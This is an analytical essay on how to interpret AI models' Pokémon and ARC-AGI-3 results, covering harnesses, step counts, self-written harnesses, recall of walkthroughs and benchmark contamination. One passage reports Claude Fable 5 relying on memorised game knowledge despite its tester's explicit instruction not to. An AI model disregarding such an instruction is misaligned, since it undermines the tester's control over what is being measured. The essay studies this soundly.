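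The main experiment in the same paper included an extreme case of repetition. Players chose a potion to brew and had to discover its recipe by trial and error. GPT-5.4, which used the same kind of web page as the human participants, tended to choose the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked. Its recipes were right in 27% of the learning trials. The game involves no luck, so repeating a wrong recipe never works. GPT-5, which played a text version, mostly repeated recipes that had worked. GPT-5.4 may have been less able to use feedback, or it may have misread the page. Molinaro and colleagues had kept their main tests to text to avoid this ambiguity.

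## How much of a win is due to the software around the model?

Much of the evidence for planning and persistence comes from models that had help from a harness. The harness kept the map that Gemini used to get through the Safari Zone, and it stored Gemini's goals during the long training for Misty. A win on a livestream depends on the model, the harness and sometimes a developer who keeps changing the harness. To find out how much of a win is due to the model, researchers have to vary either the model or the harness and hold the other fixed, which few have done.

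### What harnesses supply

The table lists the main kinds of help and the weakness each one covers. PokéAgent is a harness that researchers built for a competition.

| What the harness supplies | Weakness it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position, walkable squares and team data from the game's memory | Misreading the screen | Claude, GPT and Gemini streams |
| A map that fills in as the model explores | Forgetting where it has been | GPT and Gemini streams |
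| Route-finding | Getting one move wrong in a long path | Claude and Gemini streams, PokéAgent |
| A solver for boulder or gym puzzles | Planning many moves ahead | Gemini stream, PokéAgent |
| A critic | Not noticing a loop or a false belief | Early Claude stream, Gemini stream, PokéAgent |
| Summaries, notes or a list of goals | A limited context window | All of these |
| Zoom and saved screenshots | Missing small details, forgetting what a place looked like | Claude stream since Opus 4.7 |
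| A written guide to the game | Not knowing what to do next | Jev's run, some competition entries |

Harnesses that include a route-finder can differ greatly in how much planning they leave to the model. On the Gemini stream, the route-finder was a second copy of Gemini, so the model still did the planning. PokéAgent's route-finder runs A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and the model only has to name a destination. A win with PokéAgent's tool therefore gives no evidence about whether the model can plan a route.

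The Gemini harness also included features to reduce aimless wandering. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which reproduces Google's description of the harness, lists an instruction to explore and a map that automatically recorded each explored square and how many times it had been visited. In *Research Notes*, by contrast, Claude mostly ignored the marks that its harness put on squares it had already visited, so the same kind of aid can help one model and not another.

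Claude also made almost no use of the navigation tool after the anonymous developer behind *Research Notes* switched it on, and later used it only occasionally. The tool looks like a large advantage, but the developer came to regard it as mostly a convenience. A list of a harness's features is therefore a poor guide to how much help the model received.

Harnesses change during runs too. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the purpose of the first Gemini run was to develop a harness live on stream, and especially to find the minimum picture-to-text translation the model needed to play. The 813 hours of that run therefore measure Gemini and the harness's developer, Joel Zhang, working together. The second run, with a fixed harness, tests Gemini with the harness that resulted.

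Hershey changed the Claude harness often as well. By the time Opus 4.7 finished the game, the harness had gained the zoom tool and the saved screenshots but lost its critic, so not every change made the game easier. One viewer quoted in *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* thought a less noticeable change, letting the model queue more button presses, mattered more than the zoom tool, which Claude seldom used at the critical points. Wild Pokémon keep interrupting a player in a cave, and running away takes several presses. If each escape takes five steps and the harness clears the history every 30 steps, six encounters use up a whole cycle that the model could have spent on the boulder puzzle. Queuing the presses lets the model escape in fewer steps.

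A reader of the same post asked whether the older models would do better on the new harness. The reply was that nobody knows for certain, and that Pokémon is "too long and expensive to run" to be a rigorous benchmark.

### One harness, five models

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. They ran a 2025 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In one track, programs fought Pokémon battles against each other, and standard benchmarks predict the results poorly. In the other, programs raced through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald* as far as the first gym leader. The organisers divided this route into 15 milestones.

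To compare systems, the researchers describe each one in five parts. They characterised the livestreams as they stood when they first became popular. These are their descriptions of four systems, simplified:

| Part | Claude stream | Gemini stream | Coding agents | PokéAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (what the model receives) | Screenshot, location, walkable squares, team | Screenshot, positions of objects, which squares are passable | Screenshot, map, team, bag | Screenshot, map, team, bag |
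| Tools (what it can use) | Route-finder, knowledge base | Route-finder, code, tools it writes itself | Game controls, route-finder | The same, plus memory, progress summaries and reflection |
| Memory (what it keeps) | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Notepad, map markers | The context window | Knowledge base, history of actions |
| Feedback (how it checks its play) | Acts and sees the result | Varied | Acts and sees the result | Separate helpers that review its play |
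| Fine-tuning (training on the game) | None | None | None | None |

The scheme is useful because it lets researchers vary the help a model gets one part at a time. Some of its entries are doubtful, though. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues write that the livestreamed systems had no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions, but the early Claude and Gemini harnesses both had critics.

The researchers then ran five leading models in the PokéAgent harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes to the first badge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but its fastest run took 6 hours 25 minutes and its slowest 20 hours 45 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell between the Gemini models and Claude in both time and cost. The table compares these times with those of the competition entries and human players.

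| Player | What it was | Time to first badge |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | Person | 0:18 |
| Heatz | Neural network trained on the game, starting from scripts a language model wrote | 0:40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Neural network trained on the game | 1:15 |
| Average human | Person | 1:22 |
| Anthonys | Language model in the team's own harness | 1:29 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash in the team's own harness | 2:04 |
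| Gemini 3 Flash | PokéAgent harness | about 2:24 (average) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PokéAgent harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Claude's slowest run took 3.2 times as long as its fastest with the same model, harness and game, which is a reason for caution about all the single runs on the livestreams. Gemini's second run of *Blue* took half as long as its first, and a difference of that size could be luck if Gemini's runs vary as much as Claude's did. This comparison is rough because luck probably evens out somewhat over a whole game.

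The times also depend on how quickly a model answers, because the game in this test, unlike in the livestreams, keeps running while the model thinks. A fast model can therefore beat one that makes better decisions. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions than Gemini 3 Flash but finished later. A shared harness may also suit one family of models better than another. Google helped pay for the project and provided access to Gemini, so the developers may have tailored their prompts to it, although the results don't show whether they did.

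The competition entries show how much a harness can do. Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished about 20 minutes faster than the newer Gemini 3 Flash averaged in the PokéAgent harness. It gave its model no map data from the game's memory, but it supplied a guidebook, with advice such as which first Pokémon is strong against the first gym, and pictures of buildings the model would need to recognise. Anthonys gave its model more help. It divided the route into seven phases, each with its own prompt, found routes with A* on a map from the game's memory, and detected when the model had stopped moving. That entry took only about seven minutes longer than an average person, but the team had done much of the planning in advance.

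A capable model can also play badly when its harness is replaced. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues tried three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents used the same models as PokéAgent and received the same game information and basic controls. They struggled to stay coherent over thousands of decisions and often held wrong beliefs about their progress. Since the information was the same, the cause was probably a difference in memory, feedback or extra tools.

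PokéAgent has two helpers aimed at this failure. One independently checks whether the model has completed an objective. The other examines situations where the model is stuck and compares them with the game's own map data. At Mt. Moon, Claude's critic relied on Claude's own false record, but a helper with the real map could have identified which side of the cave Claude was on.

More information sometimes made play worse. When the researchers let the agent consult Pokémon wikis, it sometimes found contradictory advice or applied tips meant for another version of the game. They left the wikis out of their tests.

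Without a harness, the leading models made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations with characters. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues concluded that models need a harness to make any progress. That held for the models of late 2025, but Claude Fable 5 finished *FireRed* from screenshots in June 2026. Fable 5 still needed software to press the buttons, and qingze's vision-only harness also kept summaries and notes. The newest models no longer need help with seeing and route-finding, but they still need help with memory in any game longer than the context window.

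### Why step counts mislead

Step counts can put two runs in the wrong order because harnesses differ in how much play they fit into a step. Suppose one model finishes a game in 30,000 steps, averaging 1.5 button presses per step, and another finishes in 20,000 steps, averaging 4. The second model took fewer steps but made 80,000 presses, compared with 45,000 for the first.

- First model: 30,000 × 1.5 = 45,000 presses.
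- Second model: 20,000 × 4 = 80,000 presses.

The second model took a third fewer steps than the first but 44% of the first model's button presses would have to be added back to compare them fairly, so which looks more efficient depends on the unit. Opus 4.6's 30,000 steps to Victory Road would be 30,000 presses at one press per step, which was common on the early Claude stream, but 99,000 at the 3.3 presses per step that qingze measured for Fable 5.

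Karten, Grigsby and colleagues point out that different developers also report steps, actions or turns without a shared definition. In their own test, they count one action each time the agent sends button presses, however many it sends.

Even within one competition, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Deepest reached the first badge in 649 actions and Heatz in 1,608, so Deepest was about 2.5 times as efficient per action. But Heatz finished in 40 minutes and Deepest in just over two hours, because Heatz's small network acted every 1.5 seconds on average, while Deepest's language model took 11.5 seconds per action.

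Button presses are a better basis for comparing harnesses, because a long walk takes about the same number of presses whether the model orders it one square at a time or all at once. But presses leave out thinking, so a model that deliberates for an hour before each one would score very well. If a stream pauses the game while the model thinks, hours mostly measure how fast the model thinks. *SpeedrunBench* counts the game's own frames, but if the game runs while the model thinks, that count includes time the character spends standing still. Published runs would be much easier to interpret if they included presses, hours and cost.

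### A harness that the agent writes for itself

Zhang, who built the Gemini stream, also worked on a system in which the model improves its own harness. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, describe how the idea came out of the Gemini runs. Zhang had refined the harness by hand, but in the hardest parts of the games Gemini itself began to revise its strategy using its long-term memory. Continual Harness automates that revision and takes the person out of it. It works in a loop:

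1. The agent starts with a bare connection to the game. Nobody has given it tools, advice or other knowledge about how to play.
2. It plays, and the system keeps a record of what happened.
3. It turns from playing to revising its own set-up. It can rewrite its prompt, its helpers (sub-agents with their own instructions), its skills (procedures it can reuse) and its memory, and it can draw on any earlier part of the record.
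4. It goes on playing from the same point with the revised set-up, and later returns to the third step.

An agent that keeps getting lost in caves could, for example, write itself a mapping procedure and instructions for when to use it. Continual Harness makes all its changes within a single run, while other methods for improving prompts need to restart the task to compare several prompts. Restarting is impractical in a game that takes weeks and impossible in many real jobs.

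Karten, Zhang and colleagues tested it on *Pokémon Red* and *Emerald* with several leading models and measured the cost in button presses. It needed substantially fewer presses than a minimal harness and made up most of the difference between the minimal harness and one that experts had built by hand. The share of the difference that it made up is

share = (presses with minimal harness − presses with self-written harness) ÷ (presses with minimal harness − presses with expert harness).

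For example, if a model needed a hypothetical 100,000 presses with the minimal harness and 40,000 with the expert one, making up more than half of the difference would mean finishing in fewer than 70,000. The gains also depended on how capable the model was.

This result weakens the idea that a harness is separate from the model's ability. If a model can write most of the useful help itself, an expert harness mostly saves it that work. The remaining gap roughly measures what the experts added. The agent began without a harness, but it had presumably already learned about Pokémon in training.

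The method could put a false belief into the model's prompt, where the model would read it at every step. Even a false belief in a page of notes can set a model back by weeks. Unlike Claude at Mt. Moon, though, the agent in Continual Harness can go back to the record of what happened instead of relying on its own summary. How well the method works in a game that lasts months would depend on whether the agent does this often enough to catch its mistakes.

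In a second experiment, an open-source model played *Red* through the harness while the harness was improving. A stronger model relabelled this play, and the researchers trained the open-source model on the relabelled data without restarting the game. The open-source model kept reaching new milestones. This counts as fine-tuning under PokéAgent's scheme, so the experiment shows how to make a model better at Pokémon but provides little evidence about the abilities of a general model with no training on the game.

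### Jev and its coach

Jev's September 2026 win is an extreme case of help from the software around the model. Jev, made by TypeSafe, is a decision model. A program gives such a model a situation and a set of options, and the model returns one option or a probability for each (Zinner 2026, *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*). It doesn't reply in prose, so it can't write notes or a plan as Claude does, and it can't choose an option it wasn't given.

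Jev needed other software to play Pokémon Red. On the project's own page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen writes that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line introduces an advertisement for a product that guides people through software, but it is also a frank account of how the route was chosen. Jev's part was to choose from lists of options that the harness made from the game, while the guide supplied the long-term plan and, as Downing reports, Claude Opus 5 coached Jev when it got stuck.

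Giving the player a list of choices can remove most of the difficulty. Suppose the next goal is ten squares away. A player who chooses among four directions ten times has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, and only a few end at the goal. If the harness instead offers four destinations and does the walking, a player choosing at random is right a quarter of the time. Jev may well choose much better than that, but we can't tell how much better from its finishing the game. To find out, we would need to compare it with a run that has the same guide and coach but makes random choices.

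Downing's headline also contrasts Jev with chatbots that "stalled for months". Several Claude models did, but GPT-5 had finished *Red* a year earlier. GPT-5.1 had finished the longer *Crystal* in 108 hours (four and a half days), so a finish in under a week was not a first.

The run may be better evidence of Opus 5's ability than of Jev's. One follower of the Claude stream had guessed that occasional human guidance would help Claude get much further. In this run, Opus 5 gave the guidance instead of a human, and Jev reached the end. How much credit Opus 5 deserves depends on how often it stepped in, and on whether it corrected single choices or rewrote the guide and the code.

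### Does a strong harness hide ability, or a bare one understate it?

Critics of strong harnesses worry that a win may be the developer's achievement rather than the model's. Hershey kept his harness simple for this reason, and *Research Notes* says a harness masks a model's lack of long-term context and "executive function", the ability to manage its own work. In PokéAgent's battles, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues measured each model's expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Gemma3-1B, a very small open model from Google, scored 29% on its own and 53% with a harness that can search ahead through possible moves. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71%. The harness closed 24 points of the 42-point gap between the two models, so anyone who saw only the 53% would overrate the small one.

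The opposing view is that a bare test measures the wrong thing. One commenter on the Claude stream likened leaving out a good harness to testing a brain with parts of it inactive. A language model has no memory beyond its context window, so a long game without summaries or notes tests a known limit. Bare tests also tend to put every model near zero. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by hours in the PokéAgent harness, while models without a harness all scored about the same. Nobody deploys a bare model for long work, either. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues report that coding agents such as Claude Code have adopted the same kinds of harness features as game-playing agents, including memory that lasts between sessions and layered plans.

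Both sides are right about different parts of a harness. Summaries, notes, a list of goals and an independent check on finished work would help with almost any long task, so a test of long-horizon ability can reasonably include them. A map of walkable squares, a boulder solver and a route through the gyms help only in the game, so a win that depends on them is weaker evidence of ability at other work. By this standard, the best evidence comes from the Gemini run of *Blue* around March 2026, which had no ready-made map or puzzle helpers, and from Fable 5's runs on screenshots alone. The early Gemini win and the times in PokéAgent's harness count for less.

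Removing tools from a harness doesn't remove whatever the model learned about Pokémon in training. Zhang told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game, but he could not remove that knowledge, only ask Gemini to ignore it.

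## Are models playing, or recalling a walkthrough?

*Pokémon Red* and its remakes are among the best-documented games, so a model that finishes one may be following directions it has already read and using the screen mainly to check where it is. A company could also deliberately train a model on the game, since a Pokémon win is good publicity. In either case, a win would be weaker evidence of how the model would handle a long job that has no walkthrough.

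A quiz in *GameBoyWorlds* on how to progress through several Pokémon games demonstrates this memorised knowledge. Leading models answered almost perfectly for *Red* and *Crystal*. GPT-5, for example, knew that some guards want a drink and that a department store sells one on its roof, a link that a human player has to discover by exploring. The models got less than 30% right for *Prism* and *Brown*, two obscure fan-made games.

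A model can remember the plot (what to do next), the map (where things are) or the solutions to puzzles. It may know one of these well and the others badly.

### What Fable 5 wrote down in advance

Anthropic published no step count, cost or code for Claude Fable 5's run of *FireRed*, so in July 2026 the blogger qingze (Qingze Hu) tried to reproduce it. Hu's harness was vision-only and had one tool, for pressing buttons. The game was a Chinese fan translation with small, blurry characters that made the text harder to read. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40, and had reached the next road when the run ended at Hu's limit of 2,000 steps.

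Hu then read the model's reasoning. At step 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It also planned to walk north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The model did not receive the parcel until step 219. Near the end of the run, it recognised a minor opponent by his line about shorts and tried to recall his team.

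Hu had forbidden this, telling the model to trust only the screen and its notes: "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games". Fable 5 arguably followed the rule as worded, since it treated what it remembered as a guess until the screen confirmed it. Hu doubts that any wording could do better, because even recognising a health bar takes prior knowledge. Hu could see only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may not reflect what happens inside the model. But the name of the parcel cannot have come from the screen, so the evidence of recall does not depend on the summary.

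As a check, Hu ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of *Pokémon Crystal*. In 763 steps, Fable 5 never got across Route 29, the first road. Hu's explanation was that the model remembered *FireRed* like a script and *Crystal* only in outline. The test is too weak to establish that. The steps were split across three attempts, each from the beginning of the game, so an attempt averaged about 254 steps. Even in *FireRed*, the model may have needed up to 219 steps to cross the first road, which has a different layout. And if Fable 5 did as well on the *GameBoyWorlds* quiz as other leading models, it also knew the plot of *Crystal* and lacked either a memory of the map or the visual ability to get past the ledges.

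In August, Fable 5 reached the first badge of *Sapphire* in about 1,110 steps. Hu found that it had again written out the route in advance, including a robbery and a boat trip that come after the first gym, so its memory of the series extends beyond the region in *Red* and *FireRed*. It called the game *Ruby* throughout and hedged on some names, such as those of the villains' team, the first gym leader and a city. Hu had changed the harness since July, so the faster badge doesn't show that the model recalled *Sapphire* better.

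The July run confirms that Fable 5 can play from screenshots, but it was a single attempt and covered one badge out of eight. Hu extrapolates that a full game would take tens of thousands of steps and cost a few thousand dollars. This assumes that the model would keep up its early pace in the dungeons where earlier models stalled.

### A game with no guide to remember

Hu had promised to try a map that the model could not have memorised. The follow-up used *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game that came out in January 2026, in which the player is a recruit in the criminal gang. Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, gives these figures for two runs of 2,000 steps by Fable 5:

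| | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and the next road | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get there | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written per step | 257 | 461 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

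The model made about a third of the progress and wrote 80% more. It kept its notes as diligently as before and did not simply go in circles, since few screens repeated, but it got lost. At step 456 it stood in front of a healing centre and walked on. At step 1,570 a character sent it there on an errand, and it went back to the gang's base. Near step 2,000 it was still guessing where the centre was. A model that remembers the map of *FireRed* never faces this problem. Hu concluded that Fable 5's weak point is turning what it sees into a map.

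This is the most direct evidence of how much recalling a walkthrough helps, but Hu acknowledges that the new game's opening maze is much harder than the first town in *FireRed*. The harness may also have differed. Hu describes it as the same, but had loosened the instructions on notes and button presses for the *Sapphire* run and credited those changes with the run's speed. If the changes carried over, they should have helped in the new game, which would make the true gap wider than the table shows. Hu next plans to test *FireRed* with its geography rearranged, so that the graphics and rules stay the same but the map a model remembers is wrong.

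In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the Chinese version of *FireRed* and 1,999 steps. The model predicted the parcel errand and the rival's choice, but it didn't know whether the laboratory was north or south. It won no badge and finished about where Fable 5 had been at step 700. Part of the delay had nothing to do with maps. When Kimi K3 rewrote its notes, it left out that it had delivered the parcel, and it spent a few hundred steps going back to do it again before working out from the Pokémon on its team that the opening must be over. Kimi K3 is also weaker than Fable 5 in other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of remembering the map.

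### What a walkthrough leaves unexplained

People who followed the Claude stream found that the models remembered the order of events and roughly where the hidden moves and dungeon exits were, but little or nothing about how to solve particular puzzles. The models stalled longest at such puzzles, in the mansion on Cinnabar Island and in Victory Road.

*GameBoyWorlds* offers some support from short tasks, which start from a saved moment in a game and have one goal, such as catching a fish. Remembering the plot helps little with these. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B completed 38.8% of the tasks in *Pokémon Red* and 72% of those in *Bomberman Pocket*, a much less famous game. The tasks are not equally hard, so the gap itself means little, but *Pokémon Red* was clearly not easy for the model despite being well documented. The models tested, most of them small, were worst at walking up to an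 object or character and interacting with it. A stronger model would presumably do better.

Defenders of the Pokémon evidence also point out that earlier models knew the plot and still failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew the gym leaders and their order but won only three badges. This suggests that something other than knowledge has improved since then, but only if later models know no more about the game, and they probably do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck for good around Cerulean City. Some viewers thought the first Gemini model got past the city because it remembered that the way out was behind a small tree on the east side, which later Claude models also knew. Another viewer pointed out that Gemini's harness labelled such trees. Larger models also tend to remember more. When Hu ran *FireRed* with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, it named three Pokémon from other games as the starters.

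Better recall may therefore be one difference between newer and older models. Someone could test this by giving each generation of Claude the *GameBoyWorlds* quiz and comparing its score with the number of badges it won.

The third reply rests on *Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made reworking of *Pokémon Yellow*, which is a variant of *Red*. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini finished it on hard mode. VideoGamer's *I played the best Pokemon ROM hack* reports that the game changes too much to play on autopilot. A model only reciting a guide to *Yellow* should have struggled in the altered battles. But *Yellow Legacy* keeps the original region and story, so Gemini's memory of the route still applied. The win is good evidence that Gemini can adapt its battle tactics, but weak evidence that it can navigate an unfamiliar region. People also refined the harness while Gemini played.

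Memory can also mislead a model, as it did in Gemini's search for the Tea, and a model that recalls the wrong version of a game can do worse than one that recalls nothing about it.

### Games built to be unknown

A model can't recall a walkthrough for a game that nobody has published. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to make such games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few keys and clicks. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and anything resembling an existing game, and they rejected pairs of games so alike that one short program could solve both. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only those that at least two people finished on their first attempt.

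The score measures how efficiently a model learns. If a typical successful human tester needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels carry weights of 1 to 5 out of 15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15 = 10%. The final result is the average over all the games.

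Because of the squaring, a low score could come from slow play rather than failure. But the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, so any level the model finishes earns roughly 4% or more. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game would score about 0.27% at the slowest permitted pace and 6.7% at human pace. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it was barely getting past the opening levels, which are deliberately easy.

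These are some of the official scores since then. The June figure comes from Karten and colleagues, and the later ones come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 30 June (best so far) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
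| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, when no model had scored above 1.5% on unfamiliar games. Fable 5 finished *FireRed* in June, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a score of around 20% on unfamiliar games for models of its class. Both models finished a famous game that takes a person more than 20 hours, yet did far worse than people on small, unfamiliar puzzles that take about eight minutes. That pattern fits the objection that models are recalling a walkthrough. Since September, though, the leading models have matched or beaten the human baseline on games they could not have read about, so the objection no longer shows that such models need a walkthrough to play.

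The harness also complicates this picture. Continual Harness, the system that lets a model rewrite its own set-up, scored 20.54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of $774. That score isn't directly comparable with the official record of 1.5% from the same month, because Continual Harness played the 25 public games, while official scores come from 55 semi-private games that the foundation makes harder on purpose. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The developers of Continual Harness also reported the 20.54% themselves, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts such scores without checking them.

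A fairer comparison is with Hermes, another agent harness that Karten and colleagues ran on the same games with the same model. Hermes finished 70 levels to Continual Harness's 64, but scored only 8.25% because it used 15.3 times as many actions as a person on the levels it finished. Continual Harness used only 1.48 times as many as a person, mostly because it saved procedures that worked and reused them, which accounted for 62% of its actions. Karten and colleagues also had the agent rate each entry in its memory from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). This directly addresses the problem of false notes, which delayed Claude for weeks in Pokémon.

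The official harness, on the other hand, made some models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of a long history, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

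The same difference appears in the September record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the minimal harness and 99.9% in one that keeps its reasoning and compacts long histories. In the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording details such as the turn, its coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

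The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as the one the benchmark supports. Chollet's own rule is more lenient. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. His rule seems right for judging long tasks, since any agent that works for days will need some way to keep its reasoning.

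We can't tell from either figure how Astra would do in a long unfamiliar game. ARC-AGI-3 games are short, their rules never vary, and the player can see the whole board. *GameBoyWorlds* makes this criticism and proposes *Brown* and *Prism* as harder tests, with inventories to manage and goals that span thousands of steps. Its agent failed to get a first Pokémon in either game, but it ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model than those at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 table. We would learn much more from a run of *Brown* by GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

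### Have the companies trained on these games?

Engadget reported in 2025, after interviewing Hershey, that Anthropic had not trained the Claude model used in the first stream to play *Pokémon Red*. The report doesn't cover the models that later finished the games.

Hu suspected special training because Fable 5 remembered *FireRed* so precisely and because Anthropic had used Pokémon as a public showcase for over a year. But Hu recognized that ordinary web text could also explain the memory, and proposed asking several companies' models very detailed questions about the game. If they all knew as much as Fable 5, special training by one company would be an unlikely explanation. The *GameBoyWorlds* quiz is some evidence for this, since models other than Claude also knew the plot, though it did not test fine detail. GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished *FireRed* from screenshots alone, so Anthropic's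 models are not the only ones that can.

A quiz would miss training in which a model learns by playing, because this would improve its visual perception and habits rather than add facts. Karten (2026) described Fable 5's win as a scaled-up version of his own team's training, in which a small Qwen model learned to play games from images alone. He gave no evidence that Anthropic had done the same. If it had, the training might have covered many games rather than Pokémon in particular, and the skill might then carry over to new ones. Hu's run of *Team Rocket Edition* suggests that navigation skills, at least, carried over poorly.

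The ARC Prize Foundation has stronger grounds for suspicion about its earlier benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles. It believes that companies' models have trained on many similar tasks, accidentally or deliberately. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or mentioning colours, the model's reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

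Outsiders don't know whether the same has happened with ARC-AGI-3. A company could generate thousands of lookalike games and train on them without seeing a hidden one. That would explain the rapid rise in scores between July and September, but better reasoning and better harnesses would explain it just as well. The foundation keeps a further 55 games fully private for a competition in which programs run without a network connection. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in that competition for a system limited to one graphics processor and nine hours. The leading commercial models run on their companies' own servers and cannot enter, so their scores can't be checked against the best-protected games.

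## Do results from Pokémon hold for games that can be lost?

In a 2025 online debate about how fast AI was progressing, a commenter argued that the design of *Pokémon Red* would help a model finish the game even if it recalled no walkthrough. A player can't lose a badge or undo a win over a gym leader, and the game has hardly any dead ends, so a model with a fair chance of blundering through each cave and battle will "fail upwards" until it wins. The commenter concluded that the game supplies the long-term structure. If so, a win would show that a model can solve a series of separate problems, but not that it could break a long task into such problems on its own.

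General models have a much weaker record in games that a player can lose for good than in *Pokémon*. In a 2026 benchmark, they lost 20 of 23 games of *Civilization VI*. Their best published game of *NetHack*, a dungeon game with permanent death, ended well short of a win. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, they have won from none to six games in ten, depending heavily on the harness.

### The arithmetic of drifting forward

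A small model makes the objection precise. Suppose a game consists of *n* obstacles in a row. At each step, the player has a chance *p* of getting past the current obstacle and a chance *q* of making a mistake that ends the run for good. Otherwise nothing changes and the player tries again. If *s* is the chance of eventually getting past one obstacle, then

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*) × *s*, which gives *s* = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

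The chance of finishing the whole game is therefore (*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*))ⁿ. These are the results for 25 obstacles when *p* is 1 in 1,000:

| Chance of a fatal mistake per step (*q*) | Chance of passing one obstacle | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | about 1 in 34 million |

When *q* is zero, a player's skill affects only how long the game takes. The player in the table needs 25,000 steps on average, and one ten times worse needs 250,000 but also finishes. The persistence that carried Claude Opus 4.5 through 230,000 steps is very useful in such a game. When *q* is above zero, every step brings another chance of losing, and the chance of finishing depends on the ratio of *q* to *p*. To have an even chance of finishing, the player has to be about 36 times as likely to solve an obstacle as to make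 a fatal mistake.

*Pokémon Red* is close to the first row. Falconwing, a member of a Pokémon fan forum, draws the same lesson from the crowd-controlled Twitch Plays Pokémon, arguing that a player can brute-force the games and fail only by losing a battle or getting stranded. The crowd is an imperfect example of blundering through a game, though, since many of its members presumably knew *Pokémon Red* already.

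The objection has limits, because even a forgiving game stops a model that has no realistic chance of solving one of its obstacles. In the record of the Claude stream, Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the first house, and four later Claude models got no further than three badges. Finishing Pokémon is therefore evidence that a model has some chance at every obstacle, including several that stopped its predecessors, but it is much weaker evidence that the model avoids serious mistakes.

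### What the formula leaves out

Many mistakes in Pokémon cost the player progress without ending the run. Using Dig to leave Victory Road, for example, resets its boulder puzzles. Suppose a cave has *k* puzzles and the player has a chance *r* per step of leaving and resetting them all. The average number of steps to get through is

((1 + *r* ÷ *p*)ᵏ − 1) ÷ *r*.

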